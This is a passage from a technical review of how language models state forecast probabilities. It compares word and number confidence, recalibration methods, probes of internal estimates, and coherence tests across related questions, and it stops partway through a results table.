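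Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal steps at which rounding forecasts stopped causing a statistically detectable loss. For superforecasters, the average was 11.3 steps. Overall skill, practice and an hour of training all predicted a higher number, while education and numeracy scores didn't. People who answered more questions would have had higher numbers anyway, because more data makes small losses easier to detect.

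The study measured only the loss from coarse categories. No one in it forecast in words, so it can't show whether people think differently when they do. Its results are compatible with the experiments in which people did equally well with words and numbers. In one of those experiments, people mostly used about 15 phrases each. Using fifteen equal categories would cause a loss of only about 0.0004, which is too small for such an experiment to detect.

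The best model forecasters now perform about as well as superforecasters, which suggests that limiting them to seven evenly spaced words would lose some information. This is true only if a model's numbers make finer distinctions than the words do. If a model gives 5% to everything it considers unlikely, replacing "5%" with "very unlikely" loses nothing. Researchers could check for this loss by applying the same rounding test to a model's forecasts on resolved questions.

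### Whether the number matches the model's internal estimate

A model might also have a better estimate than the one it writes down. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The questions came from news stories and had short answers, such as the court where a hearing would take place. The model read retrieved articles, gave an answer and stated the probability that it was right, so it was partly forecasting and partly rating its own answer.

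The researchers trained a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the model's answer will be correct. On 3,020 test answers, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model stated. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%.

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe and the stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), so Sarfati and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model's overconfidence is mainly a failure to report information it already has. The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and the same data could have been used to correct the stated probabilities, for instance by changing 93% to 70%. In the paper's test on competition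 mathematics, stated probabilities corrected this way were slightly better calibrated than the probe for one of the models.

The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for its stated probabilities. No correction that keeps the stated numbers in the same order could close that gap. The probe still had a clear advantage after the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning had already revealed a probability. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

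The stated number still reflects something stable inside the model. When the researchers made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning first, its average confidence on each question was nearly the same as with reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Its answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions.

### Whether the number matches the model's decisions

Another way to check a stated probability is to see whether the model acts on it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition, such as heart disease or diabetes. In a separate conversation, the models had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. These questions were about existing facts rather than future events.

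If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, its decision should add no information. Suppose a model gives each of several patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model must have used information that its "30%" left out.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Using the decision alongside the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A second test checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed.

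Rounding alone could cause a model to fail the first test. If a model writes "30%" for both 27% and 33% but bases its decisions on the finer estimate, those decisions will reflect information that the stated forecast leaves out. A short word list would leave out more, so a model answering in words would probably do worse on this test even if its judgment were the same.

### The same tests with words

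Researchers have run similar tests on confidence given in words, but not on forecasts. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked Gemma 3 27B trivia, mathematics and general-knowledge questions and had it pick a confidence phrase, such as "Almost certain". The model's internal activity at the line break right after the answer contained information about its confidence, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When they copied this activity from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the model chose a less confident phrase, although the question and answer hadn't changed.

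The researchers found the same pattern when they asked for a number from 0 to 100. This suggests that words and numbers are two ways of reporting the same internal estimate, at least for this model and these questions. If so, differences in accuracy between the formats should come mainly from how the model converts that estimate into a word or a number.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* comes closest to testing models' words against their decisions. Four models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and rated each answer on the study's ten-phrase scale. In a separate run, they could decline to answer. The phrases helped predict when each model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for its token probabilities, which were a better guide than the phrases to whether the answer was right. So the phrases reflect something that guides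 the models' behaviour. But the scale is nearly numerical, and the researchers didn't test whether the decisions contained information about the right answer that the phrases left out. No published study seems to have run either kind of test on forecasts that a model gives in words.

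## Calibration of word and number answers compared

Language models seem to be about equally well calibrated in words and in numbers when both formats get the same correction based on past answers. Many published comparisons instead correct only one format, or convert words to probabilities with a table that suits some models better than others, so their results depend more on the scoring than on the format. The direct comparisons also use trivia, science questions and translations, so they provide only indirect evidence about forecasts.

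### Five models in 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of word and number answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models answered 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. In one version, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. In another, it described that likelihood with a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

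The researchers translated the phrases into numbers using two tables. One came from a social media survey of 123 people, and the other was fitted to the model's own answers on a separate set of questions. Phrases that a model rarely used kept their survey values in the second table.

GPT-4's results on the science questions show how much the translation matters:

| GPT-4, science questions | ECE as given | ECE after adjustment | Brier score after adjustment |
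|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 |
| Words, survey values | 0.148 | 0.024 | 0.170 |
| Words, fitted values | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.172 |

In the first column, words look far better than numbers, especially with fitted values, partly because a fitted table sets each phrase to its observed accuracy. This almost guarantees a low ECE on similar questions. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and expresses the same confidence in every answer. If it always writes "95%", its ECE is 0.25. If it always writes "almost certain" and a fitted table maps that phrase to 70%, its ECE is zero. The two answers carry the same information, and changing "95%" to 70% would also reduce the ECE to zero.

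The other two columns show the results after Tian and colleagues adjusted all three sets of confidences with *temperature scaling*, which makes every confidence more or less extreme by the same rule:

adjusted p = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

Here β is a single number chosen to give the best logarithmic score. The formula raises the odds to the power β. At β = 0.5, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). A β above 1 makes confidences more extreme, and 50% always stays at 50%.

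This adjustment cut the ECE of the numbers by more than half. The gap between numbers and fitted words shrank from 0.173 to 0.032, and the Brier scores became nearly equal, with numbers very slightly ahead. The ECE of the fitted words rose, which can happen because the adjustment optimizes the logarithmic score, not ECE.

The pattern also holds on average. These are the means for all five models on the trivia and science questions:

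| Five models, two question sets | ECE as given | ECE after adjustment | Brier score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.178 |
| Words, survey values | 0.131 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Words, fitted values | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.179 |

Even before the adjustment, numbers and words with survey values were about equally well calibrated on average, but individual results differed widely in both directions. Llama 2's ECE on trivia was 0.071 with numbers and 0.179 with words, while on science questions it was 0.196 with numbers and 0.071 with words. The survey values stayed the same, so how well calibrated the words appeared depended on how often Llama 2 was right.

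Confidence given in numbers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than confidence given in words. The researchers measured this by ranking a model's answers from most to least confident and averaging its accuracy as they included a larger share of the answers. The mean scores were 0.803 for numbers, 0.787 for words with survey values and 0.777 for words with fitted values. The fitted values probably did worst because chance errors put some of the phrases in the wrong order.

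The averages above leave out TruthfulQA because some of its adjusted scores are hard to believe. Setting β to 0 turns every confidence into 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a good fit shouldn't end up much above that. The adjusted score for Llama 2's words with survey values is 0.383, so something must have limited the fit.

Tian and colleagues concluded that models express uncertainty in numbers as well as or better than in words. That seems right, though the advantage of numbers is very small. It agrees with the 1993 experiment in which people did equally well in both formats once the researchers measured what each person meant by each phrase.

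### The rule of equal recalibration

A fair comparison would fit the same kind of correction to both formats, using the same past questions, and then score them on new questions. Even the adjusted figures above don't quite meet this standard, because the fitted words got both temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, and a fitted table, which has one for every phrase.

The simplest way to treat words and numbers equally is to fit a table to both. Since models mostly write a few round numbers, a researcher can treat "90%" and "95%" as labels, like "likely" and "very likely", and replace each with its observed accuracy. Rare numbers can share a value with their neighbours. A table can also make corrections that temperature scaling can't. If a model is right only 30% of the time when it writes "80%", a table can replace that answer with 30%, while temperature scaling with a positive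 β can't move it below 50%.

The correction can also go wrong for technical reasons. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, describe a mistake that is easy to make with standard software. Temperature scaling normally starts from a model's raw scores, which can be any size, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities. If someone feeds stated probabilities into the same software, softmax treats them as raw scores and squeezes them together. With two outcomes, 99% and 1% become:

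e^0.99 / (e^0.99 + e^0.01) ≈ 0.73

At this step, every forecast on a yes-or-no question falls between 27% and 73%. The software then finds a temperature that spreads the values out again, so it may report that an overconfident model was underconfident.

Taking the logarithm of each stated probability first fixes this and gives the formula that Tian and colleagues used, with β equal to 1 divided by the temperature. The formula can't correct a stated 0% or 100%, because the odds are then zero or infinite, so researchers have to change those answers to something like 1% and 99% beforehand.

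Wang and colleagues applied the corrected method to Claude 2, Claude 3 and Mixtral on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, naming the emotion in a text and working out what a user wants from a voice assistant. Each model gave a probability for every possible label. The table shows the ECE before and after the correction:

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
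| Film reviews | 0.037 → 0.031 | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.034 → 0.018 |
| Emotions | 0.071 → 0.033 | 0.078 → 0.039 | 0.169 → 0.049 |
| User requests | 0.145 → 0.072 | 0.111 → 0.078 | 0.153 → 0.100 |

The correction reduced ECE in all nine cases, but the best correction differed between tasks even for the same model. The best temperature for Claude 3 was 0.64 on film reviews, where it was underconfident, and 1.67 on user requests, where it was overconfident. On a yes-or-no question, the first correction would turn a stated 90% into 97%, and the second into 79%. A correction fitted to factual questions could therefore make a model's forecasts worse. Corrections for numbers, like those for words, need to be fitted to past forecasts.

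### Newer models on factual questions

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 ways of measuring a model's confidence without access to its token probabilities. Four of them ask the model to state its confidence, one of them in words. The researchers tested two small Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5-mini on trivia, questions that require combining several facts, questions about a text within a conversation, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each set had 500 questions.

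They scored words and numbers by the same measures, but assigned each verbal answer a fixed probability and recalibrated neither format. The closest comparison is between words and a plain request for one number. The table gives averages over the four question sets. AUROC again measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Brier score, numbers | Brier score, words | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, words |
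|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.157 | 0.197 | 0.726 | 0.689 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Word answers had better Brier scores than number answers on every question set for both Qwen models, but worse scores on every set for the two stronger models. The fixed table may explain the result for the Qwen models, which were badly overconfident in both formats. If the table gives even the strongest phrase a value below 100%, it limits how overconfident a model's word answers can look. AUROC depends much less on the table, and by that measure the two formats were equal for the Qwen models.

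DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.041 worse when it chose words than when it stated numbers, largely because it got fewer questions right (74% versus 80%). The part of the score that depends only on how often the answers are right accounts for about 0.034 of that gap. For GPT-5-mini, the same part accounts for about a third of the gap. It isn't clear why asking for words would lower accuracy, but the prompts may have differed in other ways.

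When a model rates its own answers, changing the format can also change the answers, and therefore what the confidence refers to. The outcome of a forecasting question, such as whether a ceasefire holds, doesn't depend on the prompt. Any difference in Brier score between word and number forecasts on the same questions therefore comes from the forecasts and the translation of words into numbers.

Wang and Zhang accurately rank words last of the four stated-confidence methods, but the comparison is a little unfair. On the three question sets without answer options, the average ECE was 0.254 for words and 0.235 for a single number. It was much lower, at 0.141, when the model listed several possible answers, including "None of the above", and gave each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. That method differs from the word prompt in both the format and the number of answers the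 model considers. The evaluation didn't include a method in which the model rates several answers in words, such as calling one "likely" and another "unlikely".

Asking a model to consider several answers may help even after recalibration, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2023 study, asking for four guesses instead of one reduced the average ECE of numerical answers on trivia and science from 0.138 to 0.074. But after temperature scaling, the Brier score was 0.181 with four guesses and 0.178 with one, so the extra guesses mainly made the models less overconfident. In the 2026 evaluation, the full list of probabilities also raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77, which suggests that the answers became more informative.

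### Confidence in translated words

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, found a large advantage for a word scale in a different task. Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B had translated English texts into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and human annotators had marked the errors. The researchers asked each model how confident it was that each word of its translation was correct. In one prompt, they asked for a number from 0 to 1. In another, they offered six steps from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which they converted to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.

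The average ECE was 0.26 with numbers and 0.12 with the word scale for Aya, and 0.24 and 0.09 for Llama. But numbers were better at separating correct words from errors, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.53 for Aya and 0.62 against 0.59 for Llama. All four AUROCs are poor, since guessing gives 0.5.

The ECE results are weak evidence that word answers are better calibrated, because errors were rare. The study includes a baseline that randomly marks parts of the translation as wrong, at the actual error rate. The baseline's scores imply that about 4% of Aya's output and 6% of Llama's was wrong. A model that always answered "very certain" would therefore detect no errors but have an ECE of about 0.04 or 0.06, which is better than either format achieved.

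The two prompts also differed in strictness. Under the number prompt, the model had to look for any deviation, including subtle shifts in tone and style, and mark a phrase down if a more natural version was possible. The word prompt mentioned major and minor errors but was less demanding. A stricter standard lowers confidence, which makes ECE worse when nearly everything is correct. The models were underconfident overall, so the difference in prompts could explain much of the gap.

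On the word scale, the models answered with a letter from a to f instead of writing the words, and the prompt explained what each letter meant. The numbers were hardly finer than the letters, since 97% of Aya's were multiples of 0.2. The experiment therefore compares two short scales with different instructions more than it compares "likely" with "70%". Because Marashian and colleagues recalibrated neither format, the AUROC figures are the better guide, and they are slightly better for numbers.

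### When the two formats get different measures

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 250 trivia questions and on questions from a range of academic subjects. The models could express their confidence in words, in numbers, in both or not at all. For the trivia, they also played roles such as an employee talking to a boss.

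The researchers scored the numbers by ECE. For words, they used Yule's Y, which measures whether a model uses strengtheners such as "certainly" with right answers and weakeners such as "possibly" with wrong ones. The usual formula is:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and c and d are the same counts for answers with a weakener. Suppose a model uses strengtheners in 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and weakeners in 25 right and 25 wrong. Then √(ad) is three times √(bc), and Y = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect use, 0 means no connection between the wording and whether the answer is right, and −1 means completely reversed use.

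Expected calibration error (ECE) for number answers reached 0.44 in the worst cases, and Y for word answers ranged from perfect use to reversed use. These results can't show which format is better, because ECE measures only calibration, while Y measures a kind of discrimination and doesn't depend on what probability "certainly" stands for. The models also chose when to use each format, so the two scores cover different sets of answers. The researchers could have used a common measure, for example by treating numbers above some threshold as strengtheners and lower numbers as weakeners, then calculating Y for both formats.

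Direct comparisons are lacking partly because most researchers study only numbers. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on stated uncertainty and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, which are easier to extract and score.

### Tests on real future events

None of these comparisons used forecasts. The tests by Yuan and colleagues on Metaculus questions come closer, because their answer format mixes words and numbers. The models chose a point from 1 to 10, and each point had a label, such as "Extremely unlikely" for 1, "Neutral (50-50 chance)" for 5 and "Almost certain" for 10. This format can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the number, and the labels don't quite match the numbers. Dividing the answers by 10 turns "extremely unlikely" into 10%, while rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 turns "neutral" into 44%.

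The calibration results are also hard to interpret because the researchers compared the models' forecasts with the human crowd's instead of with actual outcomes. They first converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. If a model and the crowd both said 90%, the model would count as 20 points too high.

A second experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence about words. The researchers tested whether news moved a model's forecast in the same direction as the crowd's. They first asked for a forecast before and after the news and subtracted one from the other. Then they asked directly whether the news should move the forecast "Up" or "Down" or leave it "Still". The 8-billion-parameter model matched the crowd 34% of the time with the first method and 49% with the second. The 7-billion-parameter model matched it 35%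 and 47% of the time.

Subtracting two stated forecasts was hardly better than picking one of the three directions at random, which would match a third of the time. This is partly because one step on the ten-point scale is worth about 10 percentage points, so a model could not report that the news had moved its forecast by 3 points. Subtraction also combines the small errors in the two forecasts. The result suggests that a direct question in words can work better when someone only needs to know the direction of a change. It doesn't show that "likely" is a better forecast than "70%", and larger models may not need the direct question.

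A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask a model for a number and, in a separate conversation, for a word on each of 1,000 forecasting questions. Once the outcomes were known, they could fit a table to each format on half of the questions and compare Brier scores on the other half. If the two scores for the same question typically differed by about 0.1, the average difference over 500 questions would have a standard error of about 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045. The test could detect a difference of 0.01, the loss from a consistent 10-point mistranslation, but would probably miss the loss of about 0.002 from using only seven equal categories.

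### Training models to state better confidence

Recalibration adjusts a model's answers after it gives them, while training can change the answers it gives. In the 2022 experiment with GPT-3, researchers trained word and number answers separately and got similar results, so the experiment does not show whether improving the calibration of a model's numbers also improves that of its words.

Ordinary training may make word answers less well calibrated. Companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakeners and scored plain statements higher. A model trained this way learns to leave out "possibly" even when it would be appropriate. Ulmer and colleagues also counted uncertainty expressions in four datasets that developers use to teach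 models to follow instructions, and strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in three of them. Numbers may have a similar bias, since another study they cite found that training on human preferences favours highly confident replies in general.

Several methods aim to correct this. The most common first calculates a target confidence for each training answer, for instance from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. It then adds this confidence to the answer, as a number or a matching phrase, and trains the model on the result. In LACIE, a second model plays a listener that accepts or rejects each answer, and the first model learns to sound confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong.

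In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to express confidence in numbers, then turn the numbers into words. The model writes several replies to the same question and gives each sentence a confidence score. The training program compares each score with the sentence's consistency, meaning how well it agrees with other replies from the model. A reply's faithfulness, F, is the share of its sentences whose confidence score is close to their consistency.

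The new element is that the model must also predict F for its own reply. The quality of that prediction is:

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

If 8 of 10 sentences match, the faithfulness score F is 0.8. Predicting an F of 0.3 gives Z = 0.75, and predicting 0.8 gives Z = 1. When a reply is more faithful than the average for that question, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the reply's training signal by 1 + Z, which is 1.75 or 2 in this example. The model therefore learns most from replies that state its confidence faithfully and whose faithfulness it predicts accurately. Separate rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy keep the model from becoming faithful but wrong.

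Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The improvement carried over to other tasks even though the training used a single dataset, and accuracy didn't fall.

In the second stage, another language model receives hedges suited to each sentence's score and rewrites the reply to include them, so a low score might become "it's possible that". People preferred the rewritten replies to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average, but they were judging qualities such as naturalness, variety and helpfulness, which are separate from calibration.

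The gain in numbers carries over to words here because the words are translations of the numbers. This design would also suit forecasting. A system could produce and recalibrate a number, then add a phrase for readers who want one, and the only loss would come from the phrases' coarser scale. But this doesn't show that a model with better numbers would also choose better words when asked for them directly. It could well do so, since words and numbers seemed to draw on the same internal estimate in the experiments with Gemma 3. The outcome would depend on whether training improved the estimate or only the way the model turns it into a number.

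Consistency is also a doubtful target for forecasts. A model that gives an event a 70% chance might still answer "Yes" every time, so training towards consistency would make its forecasts overconfident. The event's actual outcome is a safer target, and both formats could use it. A training program can compute a Brier score directly from a stated number, and from a word once a table assigns the word a probability.

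## Coherence across related questions

Researchers can check a model's forecasts for contradictions immediately, but they must wait for outcomes to measure calibration. Even strong models often contradict themselves when they answer related questions in separate conversations, though the evidence for this comes from numerical forecasts. Forecasts in words are harder to check because the table used to convert them to numbers can create or hide contradictions.

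### The rules that link forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of holding until spring (event A) and gives peace talks a 50% chance of opening by then (event B). The rules of probability limit what the same forecaster can give to related questions:

| Rule | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | The ceasefire has a 40% chance of failing |
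| "And" | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Both happen: between 10% and 50% |
| "Or" | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | At least one happens: between 60% and 100% |
| "And" with "or" | P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | If "and" gets 40%, "or" must get 70% |
| Conditions | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | If the ceasefire holds, talks have a 0.4 / 0.6 = 67% chance |
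| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B) | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% |

The "and" and "or" rules allow a range of answers, so they are easier to satisfy than the others. The last rule, the law of total probability, makes the overall forecast a weighted average of two conditional ones. The ceasefire has an 80% chance if talks open and 40% if they don't, so its overall chance must be between those figures.

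*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested models on these six rules and four others. One of the four is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. Two are variations on the "or" and condition rules, and the last is that rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast.

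### Measuring a contradiction by a trader's profit

Paleka and colleagues measure how serious a contradiction between forecasts is by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Because every contradiction is measured in the same unit, a forecaster's error in giving an event 70% and its opposite 40%, which should sum to 100%, can be compared with a violation of the rule for "and".

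One way to measure incoherence is to treat each forecast as a price in a market. A trader can move the price of an event from p to p′, and then earns log(p′) − log(p) if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the forecasts are incoherent, the trader can move the prices to coherent values and profit whatever happens, which is impossible when the forecasts are already coherent. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

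For an event with forecast a and an opposite with forecast b, the best new price for the event is:

p = √(a(1 − b)) / (√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

and the violation is:

V = −2 × log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the two square roots are √0.42 = 0.648 and √0.12 = 0.346. Their sum is 0.9945, so p = 0.648 / 0.9945 ≈ 0.65 and V = −2 × log(0.9945) ≈ 0.011. The trader lowers the event's price from 0.70 to 0.65 and its opposite's price from 0.40 to 0.35. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.072 on the first trade and gains 0.083 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.149 on the first and loses 0.138 on the second, so the profit is 0.011 either way.

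The new probability is also a sensible correction. The forecast of 40% for the opposite implies 60% for the event, so the forecaster has in effect given the event both 70% and 60%. The formula averages the two in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for opposite events produce a violation of about that size. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total that is 10 points away from 100%, but their violation is 0.057.

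Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a simpler version in which the prices stay fixed and the trader's stakes add up to 1. Against forecasts of 70% and 40%, the trader sells half a bet on each outcome, collects 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50, for a profit of 0.05. This profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, which is lowering each one by 5 points. Unlike the first measure, this one gives a 10-point gap the same score anywhere on the scale.

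### How often models contradict themselves

Paleka and colleagues built their sets of related questions from 242 questions on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles. They asked each question separately and required a number. The table shows how often two of the models failed on the news questions:

| Rule | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 43% | 52% |
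| "And" | 20% | 23% |
| "Or" | 13% | 48% |
| "And" with "or" | 38% | 57% |
| Conditions | 88% | 66% |
| Total probability | 27% | 45% |

OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, but its average violation over all ten rules was about twice that of GPT-4o-mini.

Some contradictions follow a pattern that psychologists already knew from people. In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events in or by 2025. Half the pairs concerned English weather and half concerned politics and society, such as Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, the researchers combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as:

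P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

As with people, the result depended on how many terms the sum added and subtracted. Sums with equal numbers of each were near zero. Sums with one extra added term, like this one, were too high, and those with two extra were too high by about twice as much.

A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.8 × p + 0.1 instead of the probability p. If A has a 30% chance and "B but not A" has a 20% chance, then "A or B" has a 50% chance. The forecaster reports 34%, 26% and 50%, so the two parts add up to 60% instead of 50%. The extra 10 percentage points arise because the sum of the parts includes the added 0.1 twice, while the forecast for "A or B" includes it only once.

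The same forecaster would pass the test of opposites, reporting 34% for A and 66% for its opposite. So the experiments with people don't rule out a pull towards 50% in either format, even though judgments of opposite statements added up to about 100% in both words and numbers.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models combine their evidence with a prior expectation near the middle of the scale, as one theory says people do. They acknowledge that their results can't distinguish this from a rival theory, in which random noise distorts the judgments, because both predict the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

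The best current models do much better on at least one demanding test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, using 1,590 prompts for each. The questions required the models to infer something unstated from invented records, rather than forecast real future events.

In one example, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and their track records give clues about whether each source is careful or careless. The model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one particular source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers are 30.7% for closure, 25.8% for the source being careful, 11.4% for closure if it is careful, and 37.4% for closure if it is careless. They satisfy the law of total probability because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742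 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model answers each question in a separate conversation, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

Potash measured the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
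| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The gaps average 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points for the top two models. Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they differ from the others in many other ways. Better evidence comes from questions that Potash asked in three wordings. None of the seven models answered more coherently with the wording that led it to reason for longer.

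One of Potash's comparisons is between records that gave all the probabilities as figures and records that described them in phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful". The models had to answer in numbers in both cases. On the most complicated questions, which required combining several claims, the average gap for GPT-6.1 Sol was 0.01 with figures and 0.16 with phrases, and for Gemini it was 0.17 with figures and 0.64 with phrases. On simpler questions about mechanical faults, the average gap was 0.11 or less for six of the seven models, even with phrases. So models can read a verbal description consistently, but they seem to struggle to do so across several linked questions.

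Coherence also depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. When the questions were asked separately, the trader's guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were identical every time. Asking for the probabilities together is therefore the better way to get coherent numbers for a known set of related events.

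### Does coherence predict accuracy?

If more coherent models were reliably more accurate, researchers could rank forecasters without waiting for outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure compares each contradiction with the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by running 400 simulations. Its correlations with the Brier scores were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

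Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. Violations of the condition rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score. For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters with more of these contradictions tended to be slightly more accurate.

These correlations come from only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions, and many of those were the same model run with and without written reasoning. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so 0.49 could easily be due to chance. Better models may also be better at both tasks. But error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so contradictions may predict forecasting accuracy a little better than general ability does.

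Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. However, all the forecasts were about stock returns, and the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Training a model to forecast accurately can make it more coherent on some tests and less coherent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast. On the coherence tests by Paleka and colleagues, the training reduced violations by 15% overall and by 75% for questions joined by "and", but increased them by 46% for pairs of opposite questions.

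Contradictions can also help identify which of a single model's answers to distrust. In Potash's test, answers with a gap above 0.5 had about two to five times the error of answers with a gap below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since if two routes to the same probability disagree by a lot, at least one must be far from the truth. But the gap doesn't show which one. When the two answers disagreed, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

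### What repairing the forecasts achieves

Once a researcher has found a contradiction, it is easy to remove. Paleka and colleagues built a system that takes a question, generates related ones, asks GPT-4o-mini for all the forecasts and replaces the original forecast with the trader's coherent price. They applied the repair up to four times. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds:

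| Rule used for the repair | Violations of that rule | Violations of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
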